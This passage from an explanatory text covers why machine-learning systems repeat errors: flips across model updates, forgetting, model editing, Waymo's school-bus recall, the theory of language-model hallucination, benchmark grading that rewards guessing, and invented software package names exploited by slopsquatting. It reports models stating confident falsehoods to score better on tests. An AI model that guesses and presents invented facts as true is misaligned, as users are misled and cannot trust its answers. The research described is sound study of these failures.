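The weight was 1 for photographs that the old network had misclassified and 6 for those it had classified correctly. Retraining the same network with these weights lowered the negative flip rate, the share of photographs that the old network classified correctly and the new one misclassified, from 6.4% to 2.4%. The overall error rate rose from 30.3% to 30.5%.

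Focal distillation also preserved old mistakes. According to the published rates, 93% of them recurred with it and 79% without it. When ResNet-50 replaced the smaller network, one version of the method prevented new errors on 2.0% of the photographs but also prevented fixes on 2.5%. Yan and colleagues tried training the new network to imitate the old one only where the old one was right, but the flip rate then fell only to 5.3%. They concluded that the new network has to learn the old one's behavior from all the examples to avoid flips.

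The researchers also tested ensembles, groups of networks whose outputs are averaged into one answer. With 16 networks in both the old and the new ensemble, only 1.7% of the photographs went from right to wrong, and the error rate was also lower, at 26%. About 93% of the old ensemble's errors recurred in the new one. Averaging removes much of the variation that comes from the random start of training, so two ensembles share more of their errors than two single networks do. Running 16 networks takes about 16 times as much computation, which the researchers considered impractical for large systems.

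In Xie's language tests, when the old and new models had the same design, an ensemble of five models reduced flips by 56%, compared with 31% for distillation. When the new model was larger, distillation reduced flips by 36%, compared with 21% for the ensemble. Neither method was reliable on every task. For example, distillation raised the flip rate on one task from 3.6% to 4.3% when the design stayed the same.

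Echterhoff and colleagues gave the new model an adapter that learned from both versions. At each token of the training text, training pulled the adapted model toward the new version's probabilities if it had predicted the right token, and toward the old version's if it had not. For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the adapter cut flips on the continuation test from 10.3% to 6.1% and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. It also reduced the share of old errors that recurred from about 62% to 53%, so avoiding new errors does not always mean keeping more old ones. The researchers suggest that the adapter combined knowledge from the two versions.

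The method helped little when the new version was already much better than the old one. In one such update, flips increased slightly. In another, the old model solved only 3.4% of mathematics problems, and imitating it lowered the new model's accuracy from 30% to 27%. The method could also pass on the old model's biases.

Echterhoff and colleagues see some value in repeating errors. They argue that if the new model cannot give the right answer, it should preferably give the same wrong answer as the old one, because users may have learned to work around it.

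### How new training erases old skills

An update can do much more damage if developers continue training an existing model on new material alone. Catastrophic forgetting happens because this training measures only the loss on the new examples, so nothing stops the weights from moving to values that work badly for the old ones.

The two-weight model that learned examples A and B illustrates this. Its weights approached (−1, 2), which gave the right output for both. We then add example C, with inputs (1, 0.8) and target −1. Its inputs are close to A's, (1, 1), but it needs the opposite answer.

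| Training | Weights | Output for A (target +1) | Output for B (target −1) | Output for C (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On A and B | (−1, 2) | 1.0, right | −1.0, right | 0.6, wrong |
| Then on C alone | (−1.98, 1.22) | −0.76, wrong | −1.98, right | −1.0, right |
| On A, B and C together | (−1.19, 1.43) | 0.24, right | −1.19, right | −0.05, right |

Training on C until its output is exact makes the model forget A, but training on all three examples together finds weights that give each one the right sign. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, but they have to keep the old data and use more computation to train on it again. In this example, the outputs for A and C also end up close to zero, so a small later change could make either one wrong.

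Other methods keep the new model close to the old one, such as by penalizing changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. Yan and colleagues point out that these methods preserve the old model's behavior whether it was right or wrong. In their experiments, new versions that started from the old version's weights and trained on more data still got some answers wrong that the old version had gotten right.

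Sheng and Lu cite two 2025 studies that disagree about whether a model forgets more when training changes its output probabilities more. One found that the size of this change was a strong and consistent predictor of forgetting, while the other found that it was a limited and inconsistent predictor.

### Editing one fact

Model editing calculates a change to a few weights instead of retraining the model. The change is meant to alter one fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive, and leave everything else alone.

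One common approach treats part of a layer as a grid of weights, W, that turns an input pattern k into an output pattern. If k represents the company and v is the output pattern that leads to the correct name, the smallest change that produces v is

new W = W + (v − Wk) × kᵀ ÷ (k · k)

Here v − Wk is the correction, kᵀ is k written as a row, and k · k is the sum of its squared entries. This change affects other inputs too. For an input pattern q, the output moves by

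correction × (k · q) ÷ (k · k)

The last part measures how much q overlaps with k. A rephrased question with an overlap of 0.9 receives 90% of the correction, so the edit will probably work there too. An unrelated fact with an overlap of 0.05 has its output moved by 5% of the correction, which is probably harmless. The same formula produces both the spread to rephrased questions and the damage to unrelated facts, so an editor cannot simply remove the damage and keep the spread.

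Small side effects can add up over many edits. Suppose an editor makes 400 corrections of similar size, and each also shifts the same unrelated fact in a random direction, by 0.05 times the effect of a deliberate edit. Their combined effect on that fact is typically 0.05 × √400 = 1, as large as a deliberate edit. Editing methods can reduce this by choosing changes that mostly affect patterns rare in ordinary text, but the room for such changes is limited.

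An edit can also correct one instance of a mistake without correcting related ones. After an editor changes the answer to "Who runs this company?", the model may still give its old answer when asked which company the newly named person runs. The second question starts from the person's name, so its input pattern may overlap little with that of the first.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's record with school buses is a public test of Templeton's claim that a mistake will generally never happen again once its cause is found and fixed. All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, bus cameras in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between August 19 and November 14, 2025. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's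 *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counted six more in Atlanta between May and November 11.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo traced some of these violations to its own software update of August 20, 2025. The cars already had features that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could now wrongly compute that it was in the bus's way and drive on to make room. Waymo dated the first known case to September 22, shortly after most of the fleet had received the update. This resembles a negative flip, since the earlier software apparently handled these situations correctly.

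Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while analyzing a rise in incidents of its cars illegally passing school buses. The company installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17, and on December 10 it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Since the cars already had the new software, the recall required no further repair. Waymo believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

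The fault does not explain all the violations. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all between September 25 and November 14, but the two school districts had counted 25 violations by then. Atlanta's count began in May, months before the faulty release.

Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses in Austin after an update meant to fix the problem. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the city's school district, in a memo on November 20, complained of five violations since Waymo announced the update on November 5. Most or all of these happened while Waymo was still installing the update, so they are weaker evidence that it failed than the later cases. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported a 20th citation in Austin by December 1. In early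 December the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, and two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total was 24.

There were too few violations in Austin to tell whether the fix reduced their rate. Waymo's cars committed 19 in about 12 weeks before the fix was complete and five in the next eight weeks. With about three weeks subtracted for school holidays, the earlier rate would have produced seven or eight. Even if the fix had done nothing, there would be five or fewer about a fifth of the time. The number of Waymo trips near school buses may also have changed.

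At least one later violation had a different immediate cause, a remote assistant's mistake. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes the incident. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus had its lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. The Waymo software had still been unable to settle the question alone and had accepted the wrong answer.

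The cause is less clear in another case. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026) described a video from December 19 in which a Waymo car slowed for a bus but did not fully stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. In the recall, the fault was that a car stopped, or was stopping, and then drove on. The video could show a remnant of that fault or a different problem with the same outcome.

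Pickford, a school police official, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". This compares one driver with a whole fleet. A driver who meets 20 stopped school buses a year and illegally passes 1% of them would have an 82% chance of no violation in the year after a ticket, even if the driver learned nothing from the ticket. A fleet with a tenth of that error rate would still commit about 20 violations in 20,000 encounters. A fair comparison needs violations per encounter, and the counts from Austin and Atlanta do not include the number of encounters.

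In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked. It said that most of the incidents identified in its investigation took place after November 17, 2025, when Waymo completed the update, but it gave no count. If NHTSA included all 25 earlier violations from Austin and Atlanta, there must have been more than 25 after the update, far more than Austin had recorded for that period by mid-January. This is strong evidence that cars kept passing school buses after the fix, but not that they did so at the same rate, because the period after the fix was longer and the amount of driving may have grown.

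Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behavior around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That period includes the summer holidays but also the first months of a new school year, so the lack of citations suggests that later changes helped. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it, so there may still have been violations.

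The cars may have repeated the same kind of mistake, depending on what caused the later incidents, which NHTSA's new inquiry is meant to identify. The causes may not involve a neural network. A Waymo car combines perception, prediction, planning and remote human assistance, and an error in any of them can cause it to pass a bus. The recall filing attributes the original fault to a new prediction method and to the priority the car gave to clearing the way, but it doesn't specify whether Waymo had retrained a network, rewritten a rule or done both.

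## Why language models keep inventing facts

A hallucination is a plausible, false statement that a language model presents as fact. Developers can correct a model's false answer about one person's birthday, but the updated model may still invent birthdays for other people. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, repeating the same kind of mistake but not the same answer.

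According to the paper, pretraining produces invented facts, and developers have less reason to remove them in later training because the tests they use to compare models reward guessing.

### Why true training text still leads to false statements

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only on true text should still be expected to produce some false statements. They show that, under certain conditions, a model that does badly at judging whether a statement is true must also do badly at producing true statements.

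Let V be the set of plausible true statements and E the set of plausible false ones, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. The judging test takes half its items from the training text, so these are true, and picks the other half at random from E. Any language model can serve as the judge. If it gives a statement a probability above 1 ÷ |E|, the statement counts as judged true, and otherwise as judged false. The result is

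error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a statement the model generates is false, and the misjudgment rate is the share of test items the judge gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text.

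The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. The model produces each false statement above the threshold with probability greater than 1 ÷ |E|, so each one adds more than 1 ÷ |E| to the error rate. Each adds only half of 1 ÷ |E| to the misjudgment rate, which is its share of the test.

Below the threshold, the judge errs only by rejecting true statements. Suppose these statements make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the test. A well-calibrated model also gives 30% of its probability to statements below the threshold. Very little of this can go to true statements, since there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1 ÷ |E|. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore go to false statements, which is about twice the judge's 15% error rate.

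The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as the example of a single birthday shows. Suppose a model has no information about the date and gives all 365 dates the same probability. One statement is true and 364 are false, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold, so the judge rejects them all, including the true date, which makes up half the test. The misjudgment rate is 0.5 and δ is 0, so the error rate must be at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

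The bound is useful only if the subtracted terms are small. For questions, |V| ÷ |E| is the largest number of acceptable answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. This ratio is tiny for birthdays, but it is 1 for true-or-false questions, so the bound guarantees nothing for them. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

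Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up together would reduce the loss, and training usually makes such simple improvements. This fits OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's confidence matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after later training.

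### Facts that appear only once

Some judgments, such as whether a word is spelled correctly, are easy for a model because the facts follow a pattern. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so each one has to appear in its training text. Kalai and colleagues call these arbitrary facts, and they use the number that appear only once in the training text to estimate how often a model will lack them.

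Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times. Famous people, who each come up repeatedly, account for 800 of these mentions, and 200 other people come up once each. If you remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't contain that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, about 20% of further mentions from the same source would be of people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

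A calibrated model states birthdays about as often as its source does, including for people it has no information about. Nearly all the dates it gives for those people will be wrong. The 200 people who appeared once only indicate how many others are missing from the training data. They are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong, since it may have memorized their birthdays.

The exact result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

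error rate ≥ s − 2 ÷ |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.9, so the formula gives a minimum error rate above zero only if s is greater than about 0.9. With 100 million examples, the third term is about 0.015. If s is 0.2, |E| is 364 and δ is 0, the error rate must then be at least 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model could keep the error rate to about 20.1%, so with enough data the share of one-time facts is a good estimate of the lowest achievable error rate.

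Correcting one invented fact does little to prevent others. A correction usually helps with similar cases because they share a pattern, but one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. Editing a model's weights to fix a single fact has the same limit. Training on many new facts may even increase hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and others in which additional training on new information reduced hallucinations at first and later increased them.

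Other false statements have causes that a better model can remove. In ten attempts at counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", partly because models receive text as tokens instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Another cause is false statements in the training text. Kalai and colleagues leave these out of their proof but expect them to raise real error rates above the bound.

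### Limits of the proof

One objection concerns what counts as a fact. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala (2024), counted a statement as a fact if it could occur in the source of the training text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this definition ignores whether the statement is true. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 proof largely avoids this problem because V can include true statements that the training source never contains. It still requires someone to sort every plausible statement into true or false, which is hard for a biography with one doubtful detail.

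The result about one-time facts also assumes that the answers are random and unrelated to each other, but many real facts are partly predictable. For instance, a person's name and university give some clue to the language of their dissertation, so a model may guess better than the theory allows. The share of one-time facts is therefore a less reliable estimate outside cases like birthdays.

The proof does not cover confident errors, which is a more serious gap for the question of repeated mistakes. Suppose a model always gives one fixed date for each of 100 people and is right about 60 of them. It gives all its probability to dates that have only 60% of the probability in the true text, so δ is 0.4. The misjudgment rate is about 0.2, so the bound is 2 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0, even though the model's error rate is 40%. The theory predicts guesses that vary between attempts, like the three birthdays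 from DeepSeek-V3, so self-consistent errors need a different explanation.

As Kalai and colleagues emphasize, the proof also applies only to base models, which have had pretraining but no later training. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. The bound allows this because the program is badly calibrated in the paper's sense, since it does not imitate how often people state facts. Later training could teach a chatbot to abstain in the same way, so something else must explain why finished products still hallucinate.

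### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of invented facts to the tests that developers use to compare models. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains an invented fact.

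Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly, and answering "I don't know" always scores 0. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer earns 0, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, which is better than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, guessing averages 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 points, so abstaining is better. The table gives the average score for other cases.

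| Chance that the answer is right | No deduction | 1 point deducted if wrong | 3 points deducted if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A deduction of t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. A 3-point deduction corresponds to a threshold of 75%. (Kalai and colleagues give 2 points for this threshold, but their formula gives 3.) They want existing tests to state the threshold in each question. A single model could then do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold. If a test doesn't state the threshold, a model that answers less often can score higher or lower than one that answers more often, depending on a penalty that neither was given.

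Giving models a search engine reduces hallucinations but doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing, guessing still scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

The arithmetic is correct, but its effect on real models is less certain. Kalai and colleagues support this part of their argument with a short proof and a survey of tests, but they did not train models under different grading rules and compare the results. Developers can also reward abstention in their own training, however public tests are graded. And a penalty for wrong answers doesn't suit every task. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, agrees that grading without penalties encourages guessing but notes that attempts that might fail can be useful in programming.

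### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis runs a test, AA-Omniscience, that measures guessing separately from knowledge. It now has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the hallucination rate is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and declined questions. It leaves out correct answers, so it does not measure the share of a model's answers that are false. Suppose one model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 200 wrong and declines 200, while another answers 200 correctly, gets 400 wrong and declines 400. Both have a rate of 50%, but the second gives twice as many false answers.

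Leading models differ widely on this measure. At the start of November 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). Later in November, it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*.

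The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The other figures can be calculated from this score and either accuracy or the hallucination rate. The table uses this method for Carbon's and Opus's accuracy, Fable's hallucination rate, and all the figures for wrong answers. The last column applies the 3-point deduction to the same answers.

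| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score with 3 points deducted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 | about 45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 | about 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 | about 2 |

Fable 5.1 is the best of the three on accuracy alone, but the worst with any deduction shown here. A developer seeking the highest accuracy would have no reason to prefer Carbon's behavior, which is the incentive Kalai and colleagues describe. However, the models might have answered differently if the questions had specified a 3-point deduction.

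Rates have also changed quickly within companies. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88% for that model in November 2025. The successor's rate was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so the improvement came mostly from declining more questions. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which should hardly affect the rate because correct answers do not count toward it.

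Carbon answers many questions correctly and declines most of those it cannot answer correctly. These results are strong evidence that language models do not have to guess whenever they lack an answer. They are compatible with Kalai's proof, which does not apply to models that have learned to abstain.

A low hallucination rate does not mean that a model knows much, however. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* rankings, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, ranked first with a rate of 1%. A program that declined every question would score 0%. Models with low rates may also give fewer right answers. Argon's net score is not among the top three, so it can be no higher than 46. With a 4% hallucination rate, Argon therefore answered at most about half the questions correctly. It may know less than Fable 5.1, or it may decline some questions that it could have answered, and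 the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

The test uses questions with short answers, so it doesn't measure how often a model includes an invented detail in a long report. Other measurements called "hallucination rate" can give very different numbers. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post first listed GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% and then, within hours, as 2%. Neither figure is comparable with the 51% from Artificial Analysis.

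Grading has begun to change in the way Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis' main ranking gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations on it, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and declines to answer the rest, one more guess raises its overall score only if the chance of being right is above about 56%. But HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions that makes up another 10% of the ranking, still gives no credit for abstaining.

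### Invented software packages

Researchers can precisely count the software packages that language models invent by checking each name against a public registry. Programmers install ready-made code by name from registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the installation usually fails. But an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for people to install it, which is called slopsquatting.

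In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated a large 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, who had generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the package mentions from commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7% of those from open models. Churilov put the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected nearly 200,000 responses. In November he checked each suspicious name against the live registries in two rounds, with two methods per registry, and accounted for whether the package had existed when the model mentioned it.

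The share of invented mentions ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only model with open weights, was at 4.80%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared at this level but remains for smaller models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found an average of 24.7% on Python tasks across eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion weights.

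Commercial models may not have improved since 2024. Churilov's stricter checks lowered every model's measured rate by about a fifth, mainly by excluding correct code in which a package's internal name differs from its install name. The 2024 figures probably include some of the same false alarms. The newer models may also have seen the questions during training, because Spracklen and colleagues had published them.

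Spracklen and colleagues also tested whether invented names return. They took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. These two results could not both be so common if every name had the same chance of returning. For example, a name with a 50% chance on each run would return all ten times in only about one case in a thousand, and would fail to return at all just as rarely. Some invented names are therefore one-off guesses, like the birthdays, while others are stable errors that a user will get almost every time. The test somewhat overrepresents stable names, because a name had to appear once to be included.

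Random sampling does not explain most of the invented names either. In the study of eight models, always taking the most likely token only reduced the rate from 24.7% to 19.3%. One decoding method meant to make models more factual raised it to 32.3%.

Different companies' models also invent the same names. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had made up. By his counts, they are under 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but account for about 42% of all mentions of invented names. Five models guessing independently would almost never agree on so many names, so the errors must have common causes.

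Churilov suggests two reasons why models invent package names. Tutorials and forum posts may refer to a package by an informal name, which every company's model then learns. Models may also extend a naming convention too far. For example, the web framework Ember has a module called @ember/service, which looks like a separate package that a programmer could install, but Ember ships it only inside its main package. In such cases the model confidently applies a pattern that is usually right to an exception. This could explain why the same wrong name keeps returning, which the theory of arbitrary facts cannot. It also means that one company's corrections will not remove the error from other companies' models.

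### Checking names during generation

The usual remedies reduce invented packages but do not eliminate them. In the study of eight models, supplying relevant registry information with the question cut the rate from 24.7% to 11.5%, while asking models to check their own answers cut it only to 19.0%. For one model in the 2024 study, further training lowered the rate to 2.66%, but such training can make models noticeably worse at programming.

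In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prevent the error with a list of every valid name. Their program scans the text as the model produces it. Once an installation command appears, the program checks each possible next token against the list and sets the token's probability to zero if no valid name could follow from it. The command can continue only when the name is complete and on the list.

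Suppose the only registered names are "red-fox" and "red-fish", and the model has written "red-f". It gives "rog" a probability of 0.7, "ox" 0.2 and "ish" 0.1. The program blocks "rog", so the model can't recommend the nonexistent "red-frog". The probability of "ox" becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.67, and that of "ish" becomes about 0.33.

In tests on five models, the share of invented packages fell to zero, and each response took only 0.05 to 0.3 seconds longer. The method does not retrain the model, so without the program the model would go back to recommending "red-frog". Even with the program, the user may get "red-fox" when neither real package does what is needed. The check covers only installation commands, so an invented name can still appear in an explanation or elsewhere in the code.

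A registered name is not always safe. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months, at least one of them with malicious code. If the list copies the registry, the program will accept such a name as soon as the list includes it. A list of reviewed packages would be safer but would need constant upkeep.

The method works because a registry can supply a complete list of valid names. No comparable list exists for most of what people ask chatbots about. A program could restrict a model's answer about a birthday to real calendar dates, but 364 of those dates would still be wrong.

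## Why networks keep relying on shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. A network that relies on one tends to make the same kind of mistake whenever the shortcut fails. Its developers may not notice, because the shortcut also works on most of their test cases. They also have no list of the shortcuts a network may have learned, whereas a program can catch an invented package name by checking it against a registry.

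### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. It did well on scans from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

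Suppose Northside and Southside hospitals each supply 1,000 scans, and pneumonia appears in 800 of Northside's and 50 of Southside's. A network could use only the token, answering "pneumonia" for every Northside scan and "healthy" for every Southside scan, and be right 87.5% of the time. But it would miss all 50 pneumonia patients at Southside, and it would have no basis for a diagnosis at a hospital with a different token.

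Testing a network on data from different places can separate shortcuts from other things it may rely on:

| What the network relies on | Training data | New data from the same source | Data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized details of single examples | works | fails | fails |
| A shortcut | works | works | fails |
| The intended feature | works | works | works |

Errors from a shortcut also differ from random errors because they depend on whether the shortcut feature is present. Adding the Northside token to a healthy patient's scan would move the network's answer toward pneumonia.

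A cue can be useful in one setting and a shortcut in another. Grass is a good sign of a cow if all the photographs come from farms, but Geirhos and colleagues report that networks fail to recognize cows on a beach. The training data may not show which feature people intended the network to use. In a small experiment, the researchers trained a network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, so shape and position worked equally well on the training pictures. The network sorted similar pictures well, but it did no better than guessing once the positions changed.

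### Why ordinary training leaves shortcuts in place

A shortcut can hold back a model's learning of the intended feature. Suppose a model with two inputs, background and animal, has to tell cows from camels, and the background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 95% of the training photographs. The background input is +10 for grass and −10 for sand. The animal input, which is always correct, is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The background is easier to learn because its values are larger, so a small change in its weight has a large effect on the output.

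The model multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to get an output. The probability of "cow" is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−output)). With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, each photograph pushes the animal weight up by exactly the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. The average push is therefore

0.95 × wrong-answer probability on matching photographs + 0.05 × wrong-answer probability on exceptions

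Both weights start at zero, so every probability is 0.5 and so is the push. Training quickly raises the background weight to about 0.29, where the matching photographs and the exceptions pull on it equally hard in opposite directions. By then, the push on the animal weight has dropped by four-fifths:

| State of the model | Wrong-answer probability, matching photographs | Wrong-answer probability, exceptions | Push on the animal weight |
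|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Background learned | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Exceptions memorized too | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With only these two inputs, the model would still eventually classify every photograph correctly. At a learning rate of 0.01, the animal feature takes roughly 2,400 steps to outweigh the background. Without the background input, the animal weight would reach the same value in about 700 steps.

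Real photographs contain many irrelevant details, which a network can use to memorize the exceptions one by one. Every training photograph then has a low loss, as the last row of the table shows, so there is almost nothing left to push the animal weight up.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a similar model. The model had one input that was always correct, a shortcut ten times as large that was right 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of noise. The trained model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly. On new data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, it still scored below 40%, worse than guessing, after 50,000 epochs.

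The model got all the exceptions in its training data right by using the noise to memorize them, but it got only about 30% of new ones right.

Longer training does not necessarily help. When a model like this can classify all its training data correctly, training gradually moves it toward the solution that does so by a fixed margin with the smallest sum of squared weights. A solution that uses only the animal input needs a weight of 1, so its sum is 1. A solution that uses the background input needs a much smaller weight on it, because its values are ten times as large, and can classify the exceptions correctly with many tiny weights on the noise inputs. With 50 exceptions and 10,000 noise inputs, a rough estimate of its sum is 0.1. Puli and colleagues prove that training favors the shortcut when exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut input's values are large enough and there are enough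 noise inputs.

A model that used only the animal would classify every photograph correctly by the same margin, while one that used the background would have larger margins on photographs where the background matches the animal. The researchers therefore changed the loss so that it rises again when a margin becomes too large, which reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks.

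### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to favor simple features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using images with a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Either part alone was almost always enough to identify the class.

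Networks of four designs reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Swapping the photographs at random did not change their answers, but swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of these designs scored 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

A network may prefer a simple feature even when it is less reliable than more complex ones. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, one simple feature predicted the correct label 95% of the time, and several complex features always did. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. When the researchers removed that feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100%.

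Gradient starvation is one explanation for why networks don't learn the other features. Once one feature has made the loss small, little gradient remains for learning the rest, as with the cows and camels. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues introduced the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They brightened all the dog pictures in a training set and darkened all the cat pictures. The network scored 100% on new pictures altered in the same way but only 43.2% on unaltered ones. It had not learned to use whiskers and body shapes, although they were still visible in the training pictures.

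They also calculated how large the effect can be in a simplified network. Suppose every example of a class has one feature, a share λ of them also has a second, and neither feature occurs in the other class. Training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. Its probability for an example that has only the second feature is then at most

1 ÷ (1 + (δ ÷ (1 − δ))^λ)

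If λ is 0.1 and δ is 0.0001, this limit is about 72%. The network's confidence is 99.99% on examples with the common feature but much lower on examples with the rare one, although both features are perfect evidence for the class.

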